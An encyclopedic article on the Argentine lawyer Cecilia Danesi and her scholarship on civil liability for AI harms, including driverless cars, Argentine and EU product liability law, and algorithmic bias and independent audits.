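# Cecilia Danesi: Argentine lawyer and scholar of AI law and ethics

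## Who is Cecilia Danesi, and how did a civil lawyer come to work on AI?

Cecilia Celeste Danesi is an Argentine lawyer who teaches and writes about the law and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), mainly from the Pontifical University of Salamanca (UPSA), a Catholic university in Spain. A short online biography from Eurolatinstudies, *Cecilia Celeste Danesi*, lists her as director of UPSA's master's degree in the ethical governance of AI, adviser to the parliamentary network ParlAmericas and to the European Commission, and author of *El imperio de los algoritmos* ("The Empire of Algorithms").

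Danesi began her career in civil law. She took her law degree at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA), then taught and did research there. The biographical note under a November 2018 article lists one UBA subject, civil and commercial obligations, which is the law of what people owe each other, under a contract or otherwise. A later CV, in *Derechos digitales y auditorías algorítmicas*, UPSA's guide to a course she teaches in 2026-27, adds tort law (the law of compensation for harm) and "Artificial Intelligence and Law". She also took specialist courses in Europe, on contracts and tort at the public University of Salamanca (a separate institution from UPSA) and on continental law at Paris II Panthéon-Assas.

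### Liability on the road

Civil liability, where the law of obligations and tort law meet, is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. Fault-based liability arises only if the person who caused the harm was careless or intended it. Strict liability applies to harm from a risky thing, activity or product, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The usual justification is that people who create a risk for their own benefit should pay for the harm it causes.

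Under a fault rule, a pedestrian hit by a car has to show that the driver did something wrong, such as speeding or looking at a phone. A strict rule only requires the pedestrian to show that the car caused the harm.

Argentine law imposes strict liability for harm caused by vehicles, as Danesi (2018) explains in *Inteligencia artificial y responsabilidad civil*. Article 1769 of the Civil and Commercial Code applies the general provisions on risky things to "the circulation of vehicles", which makes both the owner and the "guardian" liable. The guardian is whoever uses, directs and controls the thing, or profits from it. Neither an official permit nor having taken every precaution is a defence. The law that Danesi taught and practised therefore already covered harm from dangerous machines without requiring proof of fault, which turned out to be useful for dealing with driverless vehicles.

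### The Girona thesis

Danesi turned to AI in Spain, where she took a master's in tort law at the University of Girona. Her scholarship came from the Fundación Carolina, a Spanish foundation that pays for Latin American graduates to study in the country. She had finished the degree by November 2018. Her thesis, "Daños ocasionados por IA: los vehículos autónomos" ("Harm caused by AI: autonomous vehicles"), earned the grade *sobresaliente* (outstanding), according to the UPSA CV.

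The only source for how she arrived at that subject is a summary, published by the South American Business Forum (SABF), of a talk she gave with the philosopher Tomás Balmaceda. According to it, she was looking for a challenge outside her comfort zone, a monograph during her master's led her to AI, and she learned about the technology from a private tutor. The summary's wording leaves it unclear whether she read the monograph or wrote it, since she "came across" it in one sentence and it is a "thesis" in the next. It seems more likely that she wrote it, because its subject, whether the system or the programmer is to blame when an AI system does harm, is so close to that of the Girona thesis.

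Fault is hard to assign to either the software or its programmer. Argentine law counts an act as voluntary only if someone did it with discernment, intention and freedom, and Danesi found the idea of a court reproaching software for lacking diligence strange, to say the least. A programmer can be careless. But according to a European Commission paper on liability for new technologies, which Danesi took as her guide, machines that learn and act on their own are hard to predict. A programmer may therefore do careful work on a system that later harms someone in a way nobody foresaw, leaving no one at fault. In 2018 Danesi concluded that, until a specific law existed, the rules on risky things and activities were the most reasonable ones to apply to AI.

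The 2018 article considers driverless cars, using a Spanish traffic authority scale with six levels of automation. From level 0 to level 3, a human drives or must be ready to take over, and Danesi would apply the same rules as to any other car. At levels 4 and 5, the system does all the driving, and some of the vehicles have no pedals or steering wheel. In Spain and many other countries, the driver is normally the one who has to pay, which becomes a problem when a car has no driver. Argentine law can still hold the owner and the guardian liable. Danesi had already argued that the Code's phrase "circulation of vehicles" was flexible enough to cover technologies not yet invented, and the driverless car was one of these. She concluded that the guardian of such a car is whoever has the duty to maintain its software.

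The article also gives an idea of what a tort lawyer had to learn to work on AI. It explains lidar, the laser sensing a car uses to detect its surroundings, and the algorithm that chooses what or whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable. It also surveys the early rules on driverless cars in several US states, Japan, South Korea and Europe. Many of its footnotes give June 2018 as the date Danesi consulted a web page, which places the work close to the time of her master's.

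### One book with two names

In May 2019 the Buenos Aires publisher Hammurabi published Danesi's manual on traffic damages, *Accidentes de tránsito: Daños ocasionados por la circulación de vehículos*. Her UPSA CV lists the book by its title, while the list of publications in the University of Perugia's *Dottorato internazionale in diritto dei consumi* uses its subtitle. A bookshop listing gives both, and records 422 pages and a prologue by the tort scholar Sebastián Picasso. Danesi had drawn on Picasso's account of the guardian in 2018.

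Most of the traffic manual is for practising lawyers. It covers who is liable and who can escape liability, how to calculate compensation for repairs, injury, death and moral damage, time limits, insurance, and how to prove a case with the help of a mechanical expert. A final part on "new trends" discusses ride platforms such as Uber and BlaBlaCar and ends with the subject of the Girona thesis, "harm caused by artificial intelligence: autonomous vehicles". Danesi continued to write about tort law afterwards, as one of the fourteen contributors to *Derecho de daños* (Boragina, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023), the second edition of a general work on the field.

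A month after the manual appeared, Danesi was speaking about AI in general. Oxford Talks' *Professor Cecilia Danesi*, an entry in Oxford's events calendar, lists her talk "Regulating AI through consumer and civil law" to the Regulation Discussion Group on 11 June 2019 and gives her affiliation as the University of Buenos Aires. Her UPSA CV calls her a visiting professor at Oxford, Perugia and Salamanca, and is the only source given here for the Oxford post.

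### AI and law at the University of Buenos Aires

Back at UBA, Danesi taught a course on AI and law. *Cecilia Celeste Danesi*, a profile for the women's awards of the Argentine software company Globant, credits her with opening the law faculty's first course on the subject. The UPSA CV lists her as teaching a course of that name at UBA but does not state who started it.

Her role in the postgraduate programme is better documented. A flyer for the second edition of UBA's *Programa de Actualización en Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* lists Juan Gustavo Corvalán as director and Danesi and Matías Puig as deputy directors. Classes were on Zoom, and the teachers included programmers, engineers, economists, judges and doctors as well as lawyers. The flyer advertises the programme as the only postgraduate course in Spanish America devoted entirely to the effect of AI on law.

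By the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, the field had spread well beyond cars. A UBA syllabus from that year, *Programa Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, has units on personal data, discrimination, neuroscience, work, chatbots, health, the courts and public administration, most with a section on the pandemic. One stated aim was to train a new kind of lawyer, who would join the teams that design, develop or audit AI systems. To pass, students had to attend three-quarters of the classes and produce an innovation project of at most 20 pages that offered solutions to a real problem.

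Their model for the project was Prometea, an AI system that came out of the Buenos Aires city public prosecutor's office. Under the syllabus, students examine its use for prediction in lawsuits over traffic accidents, among other things. This was Danesi's old specialism, now with AI as a tool in the lawsuits rather than the cause of the accident, as it had been in the Girona thesis.

The law faculty's Laboratorio de Innovación e Inteligencia Artificial (IALAB) backed the programme, and its projects supplied the practical cases. UPSA lists Danesi as a coordinator of the laboratory. She and Corvalán also contributed a chapter on civil liability for AI to a treatise on AI and law.

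In December 2020 Hammurabi, the publisher of the traffic manual, launched the journal *Inteligencia artificial, tecnologías emergentes y derecho*, subtitled "interdisciplinary reflections", with Danesi as its director. The first volume includes an interview with Mateo Salvatto on inclusive technologies and an opinion column by Horacio Granero on disruptive economies. Danesi's article opens the scholarly part. It still covers who is responsible for harm that AI causes, but only in its fifth section, after one on bias, human rights and gender equality and another on the use of personal data. Danesi also wrote a piece for the journal with Balmaceda, on AI in the light of philosophy and law.

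The same year, she gave a talk at TEDx Comodoro Rivadavia, an independently organised TED event in Patagonia. According to Globant, the talk was about algorithmic bias, which occurs when an automated system systematically treats some groups unfavourably.

Her publications shifted in the same direction. The 2019 entries in the University of Perugia list are the traffic manual, an article on a draft reform of Argentina's consumer protection law, and one on digital legal assistants, written with Noelia Mitelli. An article on violence in social networks followed in early 2020. By 2021 Danesi was writing about AI's effects on women's rights and about gender bias in facial recognition in Latin America and Spain. She also kept writing about liability. A December 2020 paper in an Italian conference volume discusses a European expert report on liability for AI, and she continued to publish on both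 subjects after that.

### The doctorate

The list exists because Danesi was by then a doctoral student in consumer law at Perugia, in central Italy. The international doctorate was a joint degree with the public University of Salamanca. The cover of Danesi's thesis, *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho del Consumo*, shows the names of both universities and two supervisors, Eugenio Llamas Pombo and Lorenzo Mezzasoma.

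Danesi opens the thesis with the same question as the 2018 article on driverless cars, one she attributes to Albert Einstein: what does a fish know about the water in which it swims all its life? The article was about owners and guardians under the Argentine code, whereas the thesis is about producers under Directive 85/374/EEC, a 1985 European law that makes them strictly liable for harm from defective products. Lawmakers wrote the directive for an analogue world, and Danesi examines how its main concepts, such as "product", "defect" and "producer", apply to an AI system that keeps learning after its sale.

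Danesi gives two reasons for the choice. First, consumers whose rights have been violated need a quick way to get compensation, and this directive, despite its faults, offered the only one at the EU level. Second, clear liability rules encourage investment because companies know in advance what they may be liable for. The subject was also urgent because the European Commission had proposed a reform of the directive and a separate directive on AI liability. The last chapter of the thesis examines those proposals.

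The University of Perugia's public notice *Discussione delle tesi* (2023) scheduled Danesi's doctoral defence for 10 July 2023 at the economics department's site in Terni. Salamanca's repository holds the thesis, and the UPSA CV lists her as a doctor of both universities. The CV also lists the Castán Tobeñas prize for private law, from the Aragonese Academy of Jurisprudence and Legislation in Spain.

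## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

Danesi's answer depends on which law applies. In Argentina, she would make the owner of a driverless car and whoever maintains its software pay for harm the car causes, even if neither did anything wrong. In the European Union, she works with product liability, the rules that make a producer pay for harm caused by a defective product. She concluded that the EU had to reform them because people harmed by AI would struggle to prove their case.

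The Argentine answer comes from the 2018 article on driverless cars and the European one from the doctoral thesis. Danesi kept writing about the subject between the two. Her 2020 article "Inteligencia artificial y derecho" ("Artificial intelligence and law") has a section on who is responsible for harm, followed by one on consumer rights. The December 2020 paper on the European expert report offers "new reflections on civil liability", according to its title in the University of Perugia's list of her publications.

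The list also includes a 2022 article on smart contracts from the journal *Actualidad Jurídica Iberoamericana*. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain, where the terms are hard to change later. The title links this immutability and "algorithmic influence" to contractual asymmetry, the unequal position of the two sides. Consumer law grew out of such inequality. Danesi explains in the thesis that classical contract law assumed both sides were free to choose their partners and terms, but industrial companies could impose their terms on everyone else.

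In the subtitle of *Derechos del consumidor en la encrucijada de la inteligencia artificial*, Danesi (2024) calls the reform of the EU's defective-products directive "necessary". She began her thesis research unsure whether the EU needed a reform or whether judges could interpret the old directive broadly enough. By the end, she was convinced that reform was unavoidable.

### A driverless car hits a pedestrian

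Suppose a car without a steering wheel or pedals fails to stop at a crossing and injures a pedestrian. The owner is at home, and a separate company updates the car's software over the internet.

Under fault-based liability, the pedestrian has to prove the injury, someone's carelessness and a causal link between the two. The car has no driver to blame, and its owner may have followed every instruction and installed every update. In 2018 Danesi discussed a European Commission paper that raised the possibility of exempting such an owner from liability. She saw a difficulty, because a car acting autonomously can cause harm even when it is used and maintained flawlessly. The pedestrian could try to hold the programmers liable, but cannot easily find out what they did, and what the car has learned since may explain the accident better than their code does.

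Liability is different when a human has to supervise the car. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove under a truck turning across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. According to Danesi, Autopilot had not been trained to recognise the flat side of a truck as a threat, but the driver had also relied on it too much. The authorities found no specific defect in Autopilot. Tesla, which had warned its customers to supervise the system at all times, was not liable. Nobody in the crossing example has a duty to watch the road, so a carmaker could not use this defence against the pedestrian.

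### The owner and the guardian in Argentina

Under Argentina's strict liability for risky things, the pedestrian needs to show only the injury and its cause, not why the software failed, so the software's opacity matters little at this stage. It also does not matter whether the dangerous behaviour was there from the start or the car learned it later.

The pedestrian can claim the full amount from either the owner or the guardian. Danesi treats the company that maintains the software as the guardian because it earns money from the work and has real power over the car, which it can make obsolete, destroy or make more dangerous. Maintenance includes repairs, antivirus protection and updates for new roads, signs and speed limits. Without these updates, the car may break current traffic rules.

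This was Danesi's own reading of the Civil and Commercial Code, and it may not fit every company. She cites the tort scholars Picasso and Sáenz, who hold that a guardian must have independent control, so someone who merely follows another person's instructions is not a guardian. A subcontractor that installs whatever the carmaker sends might escape liability on that ground, although the Code also counts anyone who profits from the thing as a guardian. The pedestrian may also need help to find out who maintains the software, while the owner is easier to identify.

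Danesi also considered treating liability for AI like parents' liability for their children or owners' liability for their animals. Like AI, children and animals act on their own and can be hard to predict. She found that the choice of analogy made little difference in Argentina, where liability is strict in both cases.

*La responsabilidad por daños causados por el uso de IA*, an article in the law review of Argentina's Universidad de San Andrés, favours a flexible mix of strict and fault-based liability over strict liability in every case. Which applies would depend partly on the degree of human intervention and on whether the system is autonomous or supervised. Danesi makes a similar distinction between levels of automation, but in Argentina it does not change the basic rule for cars, because ordinary cars already fall under strict liability.

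### Is the pedestrian a consumer?

Consumer law might also give the pedestrian a claim directly against the businesses that supplied the car. The obstacle is that the pedestrian did not buy or use the car.

From 2008, Argentine law protected not only buyers and users but anyone "exposed to a consumer relationship". Lawyers call such a person a bystander, for example a pedestrian in front of somebody else's car. Some jurists traced the idea to the Mosca case, in which the Supreme Court ordered a football club and the Argentine Football Association to compensate a man whose sight deteriorated after an object hit him in the face during a match. The Court held that those who profit from an activity cannot leave its safety to the state.

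The Civil and Commercial Code, in force since 2015, removed bystanders from the general definition of a consumer and kept the category only for abusive practices, information and advertising. Defenders argued that the old wording had taken a Brazilian rule about commercial practices and applied it far too widely. Critics thought it unreasonable to deny protection to people who suffer the side effects of a business just because they are not its customers. Danesi leans towards the critics, noting that judges had been using the category for people who were truly vulnerable and writing that the restriction seems inadequate.

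The pedestrian can still argue for treatment as a consumer, because the Code extends that treatment to some people who are not party to a consumer contract. Luis Leiva Fernández, a commentator whom Danesi cites, includes people harmed by a manufactured product in this group. If he is right, the pedestrian has to show membership of the group as well as the injury and its cause. The claim against the owner and the guardian does not depend on this reading.

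### Proving a defect under the 1985 directive

In the EU, the pedestrian could claim under Directive 85/374/EEC, which does not require a contract with the producer. In Italy, for example, even someone the product endangers only by chance can claim. The pedestrian must prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. Liability is strict, but the directive requires a defect, which makes it much less generous than the Argentine rule.

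It is also unclear what counts as a product under the directive, which covers movable goods and electricity. A car is clearly a movable good, but software that a separate company sends to it over the internet may not be. Danesi warned that a literal reading would leave AI outside the directive and consumers without protection, and argued for a broader reading. The pedestrian would therefore have a stronger claim against the carmaker than against the software company.

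A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety which a person is entitled to expect", given its presentation, its reasonably expected use and when the producer put it into circulation. Courts consider what the public can reasonably expect, not what the particular victim hoped for. A better model that comes out later does not make the earlier one defective.

Lawyers usually distinguish several kinds of defect, and the pedestrian's case would depend on which kind the car had. If a sensor came loose in the factory, the car has a manufacturing defect, like the exploding drinks bottles in two Spanish cases that Danesi cites. The pedestrian can compare the car with others of the same model. If every car of the model fails to recognise people at crossings, the defect is in the design. One test is whether the producer could have chosen a reasonable and safer alternative, and Danesi's example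 is a cot whose badly spaced bars trapped and suffocated a baby. If the carmaker knew its system failed in heavy rain and did not warn buyers, the defect is in the information it supplied.

In the thesis, Danesi raises two problems with these comparisons when cars keep learning after they are sold. A car may have changed so much that nobody can tell whether its original design caused the accident. Two cars of the same design may also have learned different things, so a fault in one does not prove a fault in the other.

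Opacity makes a victim's case harder to prove, and Danesi distinguishes between technical and legal opacity. Even experts may be unable to explain how a "black box" system reached a decision. The system's owner can also refuse to reveal how it works by invoking intellectual property, or stay silent because no law requires transparency. Danesi calls the result an almost "diabolical" burden of proof, an old legal expression for something practically impossible to prove. The remedies she considers are presumptions in the victim's favour, a lighter burden of proof, and "dynamic" burdens, which require the side better able to produce the evidence to do so.

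### The producer's defences

Even a pedestrian who proves a defect may lose, because the producer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the car went into circulation. A carmaker could try to use this defence for any behaviour the car learned on the road. Danesi rejects that use because unpredictability is a normal feature of these systems and the defence would leave victims without compensation.

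She also rejects the opposite solution, under which the producer would pay for any harm from unpredictable behaviour. The pedestrian would then have to prove the injury and the causal link, but not a defect. Danesi compares this to Argentina's rule on risky things and says that in Europe it would greatly increase producers' liability and discourage the development of AI. She thinks it is wrong to assume that an "intelligent" product can adapt to every situation and avoid all harm.

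This is slightly at odds with her view in 2018, when she thought the Argentine rule was the most reasonable one for AI. One difference is that the Argentine rule makes the owner and the guardian liable, and the guardian need not be the producer. But when the producer maintains the software itself, as the 2018 article recognises it may, her reading of Argentine law puts much the same burden on that producer as the one she later thought too heavy for European producers.

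Another defence covers "development risks", meaning defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went into circulation. Member states may abolish this defence, and Spain does not allow it for medicines and food. Danesi asks whether the defence still makes sense when the manufacturer keeps updating the product after selling it.

### The new directive

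On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed a replacement for the 1985 directive. The EU adopted the final text, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The new directive explicitly makes software a product, whether it sits in a device or runs in the cloud. The pedestrian can therefore claim against the company that supplied the driving software as well as the carmaker. Digital services that a product needs to work, such as traffic data for a navigation system, also count if they are under the manufacturer's control. Danesi agreed with the proposal on these points, though she expected the courts to settle the limits.

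The directive also makes it easier for the pedestrian to prove a claim. A pedestrian who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also presumes a defect if the car did not meet mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the pedestrian may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

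When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must now consider, among other factors, its learning after the sale. A manufacturer that still controls the software cannot escape liability because a faulty update came after the sale. The development-risk defence survives, but it now takes into account knowledge that became discoverable while the manufacturer still controlled the product. These rules largely answer Danesi's question about updates.

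She did not get everything she wanted. In her thesis chapter on the proposal, she calls human rights and algorithmic bias its "great absentees", and the final directive does not treat discrimination by itself as damage that gives a right to compensation. The directive also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a pedestrian hit in 2027 by a car sold in 2025 would normally still have to rely on the 1985 rules.

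The Commission's other proposal of September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, those that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. The claimant would still have had to prove the defendant's fault, but in some cases courts could have presumed that this fault caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Danesi had described rules of this kind as indispensable alongside the product liability reform.

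The lawyer Andrea Bertolini criticised the EU's whole approach to harmonising liability for AI. Bertolini (2025) examines how the definition of an "AI system" affects legal certainty and calls the distinction between high-risk and low-risk uses artificial and insufficient. On that view, better rules of evidence would not be enough, because the categories that decide which rules apply are unsound.

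### Does stricter liability deter innovation?

The main objection to stricter liability is that companies will develop fewer products, or keep them off the market, if they have to pay for harm they could not foresee. The maker of the car at the crossing might decide a system that keeps learning is not worth the risk.

Danesi replies that clear rules encourage investment, which was one of her reasons for writing the thesis. She also takes up the Commission's argument that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust, and that reliable compensation helps create that trust. Both points support clear rules, but neither shows how strict the rules should be. A law that made producers pay for every injury would be clear, but Danesi thinks it would hold the industry back. Her answer therefore depends on keeping the defect requirement while making defects easier to prove.

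The same concern explains why the new directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Spanish legal scholar Carlos Gómez Ligüerre, whom Danesi cites, doubts this reasoning because paid professionals also innovate but do not get the exemption. The exemption would not apply to a company that sold the car's driving software or supplied it in exchange for personal data that it then used commercially.

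## What does Danesi say about algorithmic bias, and how would it be prevented?

Danesi argues that AI systems acquire people's prejudices and widen existing social gaps. To prevent this, she wants governments to require independent audits of high-risk systems. Civil liability, her older subject, only compensates people after the harm has happened.

Danesi's main work on bias is *El imperio de los algoritmos*, a book for general readers published by Galerna in 2022. In his review, *Datificación, gobernanza y poder algorítmico*, Sáenz Leandro (2024) praises the book's simple classification of biases and its case for explainable algorithms. The book separates "visible" AI, such as autonomous weapons, from the "invisible" AI that makes decisions on online platforms. Invisible AI is harder to challenge because people rarely complain about a decision if they do not know an algorithm made it.

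### How prejudice gets into a system

Danesi calls her classification the "P.E.A. formula", from the Spanish words for programmer, training and learning. She had already given examples that fit all three in *AI Challenges During the Gender Equality and Diversity Era* (Danesi, 2021).

Danesi's first concern is that the groups who develop AI lack diversity and have no training in ethics or law, so they do not see how their systems can harm human rights. She contributed a chapter on AI and women's rights to Miller and Wendt's 2021 book, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Its Impact on Ethics*. In the foreword, the director of the Spanish Women's Institute raises the same concern, warning that women are absent from the development of algorithms that affect their lives.

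Danesi's example of biased training is a recruiting tool that Amazon built in 2014 to review CVs. It learned from ten years of company files, from a period when most applicants and hires were men, so it came to prefer men without anyone programming it to. A year later Amazon realised that the tool was choosing men over women for IT jobs, and stopped using it.

A system can also pick up prejudice after its launch. Microsoft had to shut down a chatbot within 24 hours because it learned from Twitter posts and had started calling feminism a "cult" and a "cancer".

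Ferrante, in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos*, shares Danesi's concern that biased algorithms could perpetuate and deepen existing inequalities. Danesi explains how inequalities could deepen using the American writer Cathy O'Neil's term "pernicious feedback loop". Suppose 30% of a company's past hires are women, and a tool trained on them picks 25% women. If the company hires those people and retrains the tool on the result, the next version will be trained on data with a smaller share of women.

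The Amazon case shows prejudice passing into a system, but it does not show the system widening the gap between men and women. Showing that would require comparing the tool's choices with the recruiters' choices. If the recruiters had been picking 20% women, for example, a tool that picked 25% would have narrowed the gap.

Image generators are better evidence that AI widens existing biases. In a 2024 policy brief, Danesi and a co-author cite a Bloomberg study of more than 5,000 images made with Stable Diffusion, which found extreme gender and racial biases. They describe these biases as worse than those in the physical world. Researchers can test this claim by comparing the share of women in generated pictures of a profession with women's share of its workforce.

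### Facial recognition

Danesi considers governments' use of facial recognition one of the worst cases of algorithmic bias. She explains that in Argentina a system can detect whether someone walking through the subway is wanted by the police, and a mistake can get an innocent person arrested. This happened in Michigan to Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, an African American man whom the police held for 30 hours after a false match. Danesi also describes how the researcher Joy Buolamwini had to wear a white mask for facial recognition software to detect her face.

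However, a wrongful arrest is not always evidence of bias. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, describes how a man named Ibarrola was detained after a facial recognition system made a mistake. He tried to explain that there had been an error, but the authorities corrected it only six days later, while moving him to a provincial prison. His case shows how much damage a mistake can do, but not that the system makes more mistakes with one group than with another, which an audit for bias would test. Such an audit could also miss an error in the list of wanted people, since the software might correctly match a face to a wrong entry.

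Danesi devotes a chapter of the book to surveillance and criticises the lack of transparency and regulation in Latin America. Sáenz Leandro would like more on the role of the region's governments, which may expand surveillance in their eagerness to modernise, even at the expense of citizens' rights. This complicates Danesi's remedy, because she wants governments to supervise high-risk systems, and they use some of those systems themselves. An auditor of police software would need to be independent of both the state and the vendor.

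### Digital violence and sexual deepfakes

Danesi's concern with women's rights extends to digital violence, on which she teaches a course at UPSA. Much of this violence involves deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. UPSA's course guide, *Violencia digital e IA generativa*, distinguishes deepfake news, which affects elections and the right to information, from deepfake pornography, which generally harms women's rights. CREST's *Artificial intelligence and gendered security* also reports that the misuse of deepfakes disproportionately affects women and that the deepfakes abusers make are often sexually explicit.

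Sexual deepfakes are not a clear case of algorithmic bias. Amazon's tool treated women worse without anyone intending it, whereas someone who makes a sexual deepfake usually chooses the victim. A generator could pass a test for bias because it works equally well on pictures of men and women, even if its users targeted women almost entirely. An audit would also have to cover misuse, for example by checking whether the generator blocks requests for nude images of real people.

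Platforms also use AI as a first filter against hate speech, but these filters can be unfair. In 2021 Danesi gave the example of the comedian Celeste Barber, who imitated a photograph of a naked Victoria's Secret model. Instagram blocked Barber's version but not the model's. Danesi's course covers censorship and freedom of expression as well as violence.

### The proposal to the G20

Danesi set out her programme for preventing bias in the 2024 brief *Auditing Algorithms As Way To Prevent Algorithmic Bias*. She wrote it with Mario Torres Jarrín, also of UPSA, for the T20, the think-tank group of the G20 economies. They call bias the main danger of AI, but they support this with examples of bias rather than a comparison with other dangers, so the ranking is more a statement of priorities than a finding.

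The full text, published by T20 Brasil, identifies two obstacles. People often cannot tell that an AI system is influencing them, and companies do not have to explain how their algorithms work. It therefore proposes starting with compulsory transparency about how algorithms are used, their objectives and the variables they consider. Evaluators could then look for discrimination, unfavourable treatment of minorities, and unreliable or unrepresentative data.

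According to the brief, most countries have gone no further than ethical principles, which without the force of law "end up being a dead letter". Danesi had made the same complaint in 2021, though her own example from that year suggests that the complaint is a little too strong. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed turning most of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines into legal obligations, so the guidelines had at least served as a draft. The brief likewise recommends the OECD and UNESCO principles as guides for binding rules.

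Danesi and Torres Jarrín call the binding framework the "Ethics governance of AI". It has seven parts:

1. An interdisciplinary committee of experts would advise the public sector and issue guides to good practice.
2. Each government would draw up a strategic plan for AI.
3. Supervision of high-risk algorithms would become mandatory.
4. Studies would identify disruptive technologies and their effects, as the basis for an international conference and a treaty.
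5. The G20 would hold permanent talks with the big technology companies and appoint a "Tech Ambassador" to lead them.
6. The T20 would carry out joint research on the effects of these technologies.
7. Schools, universities and vocational courses would teach students about them.

Only the third measure directly restricts the use of AI. The others produce knowledge, plans or forums for negotiation, and a government could adopt all six without stopping any biased system. The authors later specify that the framework must include a mandatory algorithmic audit, which is a structured check of a system's data, design and results for bias or other harm.

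They chose the G20 because the main technology companies come from the United States and China, both members, while EU law is only regional. But the G20 cannot pass laws. Its members would have to turn the recommendations into national law or sign the proposed treaty, and until then the plan would have the same weakness its authors see in ethical principles.

The brief's definition of a high-risk system is also loose. It covers any system that could do huge harm in people's lives, for example by discriminating, but it may take an audit to discover that a system discriminates. A list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, avoids this problem because a regulator can apply it before anyone tests the system.

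The brief does not specify who would carry out the audits, how they would measure bias or what would follow a bad result. Danesi (2025) answers the first question in *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la 'algocracia'*, where she says she wants independent teams from several disciplines to examine high-risk systems, much as outside auditors examine a company's accounts. These teams would also propose corrections and study a system's social and legal effects as well as its technical performance.

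### How an audit works

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and a hiring tool selects 200 of the women and 300 of the men. The selection rates are 20% and 30%. An auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one:

20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

A ratio of 1 would mean that the tool selected both groups at the same rate. Auditors often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning, so this tool needs a closer look. It would have to select 240 women to reach 0.8 if the men's rate stayed the same.

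The ratio does not explain the difference, so the auditor has to examine the tool's data and design. The tool may have learned to prefer men, as Amazon's did, or more of the men may have had a qualification that the job requires. The ratio can also be misleading when the numbers are small. If the tool selects two of ten women and three of ten men, the ratio is again 0.67, but selecting one more woman would bring it to 1.

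A good ratio can hide discrimination as well. Imagine that half of the 1,000 women and half of the 1,000 men are over 40, and that the tool selects these numbers:

| | Aged 40 or under | Over 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 250 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Men | 50 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Total | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 600 of 2,000 |

The ratio is 1 for sex and 1 for age, yet the tool selects only 10% of the older women and 50% of the older men. An auditor who checked sex and age separately would find nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but the brief's examples include a real facial recognition algorithm, made by the company IDEMIA, that was biased against Black women in particular.

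For a system that searches for wanted people in the subway, an auditor needs to know how often it wrongly flags innocent people from each group. Selection rates would be of little use. If the system flags 10 of every 100,000 innocent passengers from one group and 50 of every 100,000 from another, it is wrong about only a tiny fraction of either group, but innocent passengers from the second are five times as likely to be flagged.

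### New York and the European Union

New York City already has a law of the kind Danesi wants. According to the brief, employers who use AI to decide on hiring or promotion must tell candidates about the tool and obtain an independent audit every year. These requirements deal with both obstacles described in the brief.

However, candidates cannot easily enforce the duty to tell them, because someone who hears nothing cannot know whether the employer uses no AI or has ignored the law. The city would therefore have to look for violations itself.

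An audit also does not fix the tool. An employer whose tool scores 0.67 can notify the candidates, obtain the audit and keep using the tool unless another law, such as a ban on discrimination, prevents this. The audit covers only people who applied, so if an advertising algorithm showed the vacancy mostly to men, the ratio leaves out the women who never saw it.

The brief's other model is the EU AI Act, which sorts systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. High-risk systems must be examined for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Act also requires an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. But for many high-risk uses, including hiring, it lets providers check their own systems, whereas Danesi wants independent auditors.

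The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

Danesi has little faith in companies regulating themselves. She ended her 2021 article with the cases of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, former AI ethics researchers at Google. In her account, Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract her opinion in a paper on the energy use and biases of AI models, and then fired Mitchell, who had complained about Gebru's dismissal. Google said Gebru had resigned.

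### Innovation and protection

By 2025 Danesi was presenting audits as part of a new social contract, drawing on the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea that people give up some freedom in return for security and rights. She writes that unelected algorithms shape people's lives at least as much as a parliament's decisions do, and she calls this "algocracy". Her contract would require audits of high-risk systems, public transparency about AI in institutions and essential services, human responsibility for important decisions, and diversity among the people who design and supervise AI.

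The third requirement means that no important decision should rest on an algorithm alone. Ibarrola's detention suggests that this may not be enough. People could have listened to him, but according to Derechos Digitales the machine's result had already settled the matter. A human check protects people only if whoever carries it out has the time, information and authority to disagree with the system's result.

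Danesi wants existing human rights interpreted for a digital world, and supports new "neurorights" to protect the privacy of thoughts and people's cognitive identity from technological manipulation. She also thinks the public should learn how the technology works and take part in debates about it, because people train algorithms whenever they use them and pass on their own stereotypes in the process.

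In the talk with Tomás Balmaceda, according to SABF, Danesi argued for balancing innovation with the protection of citizens, and against taking the debate over how to define and regulate AI "to an unnecessary level". In 2025 she wrote that algorithms should be neither demonised nor idealised, and that the social contract would direct innovation towards the common good. The G20 brief goes further and lists more innovation and investment among the expected results of its programme. Its only support for this is the idea that companies benefit from legal certainty, and it does not estimate what the audits would cost.

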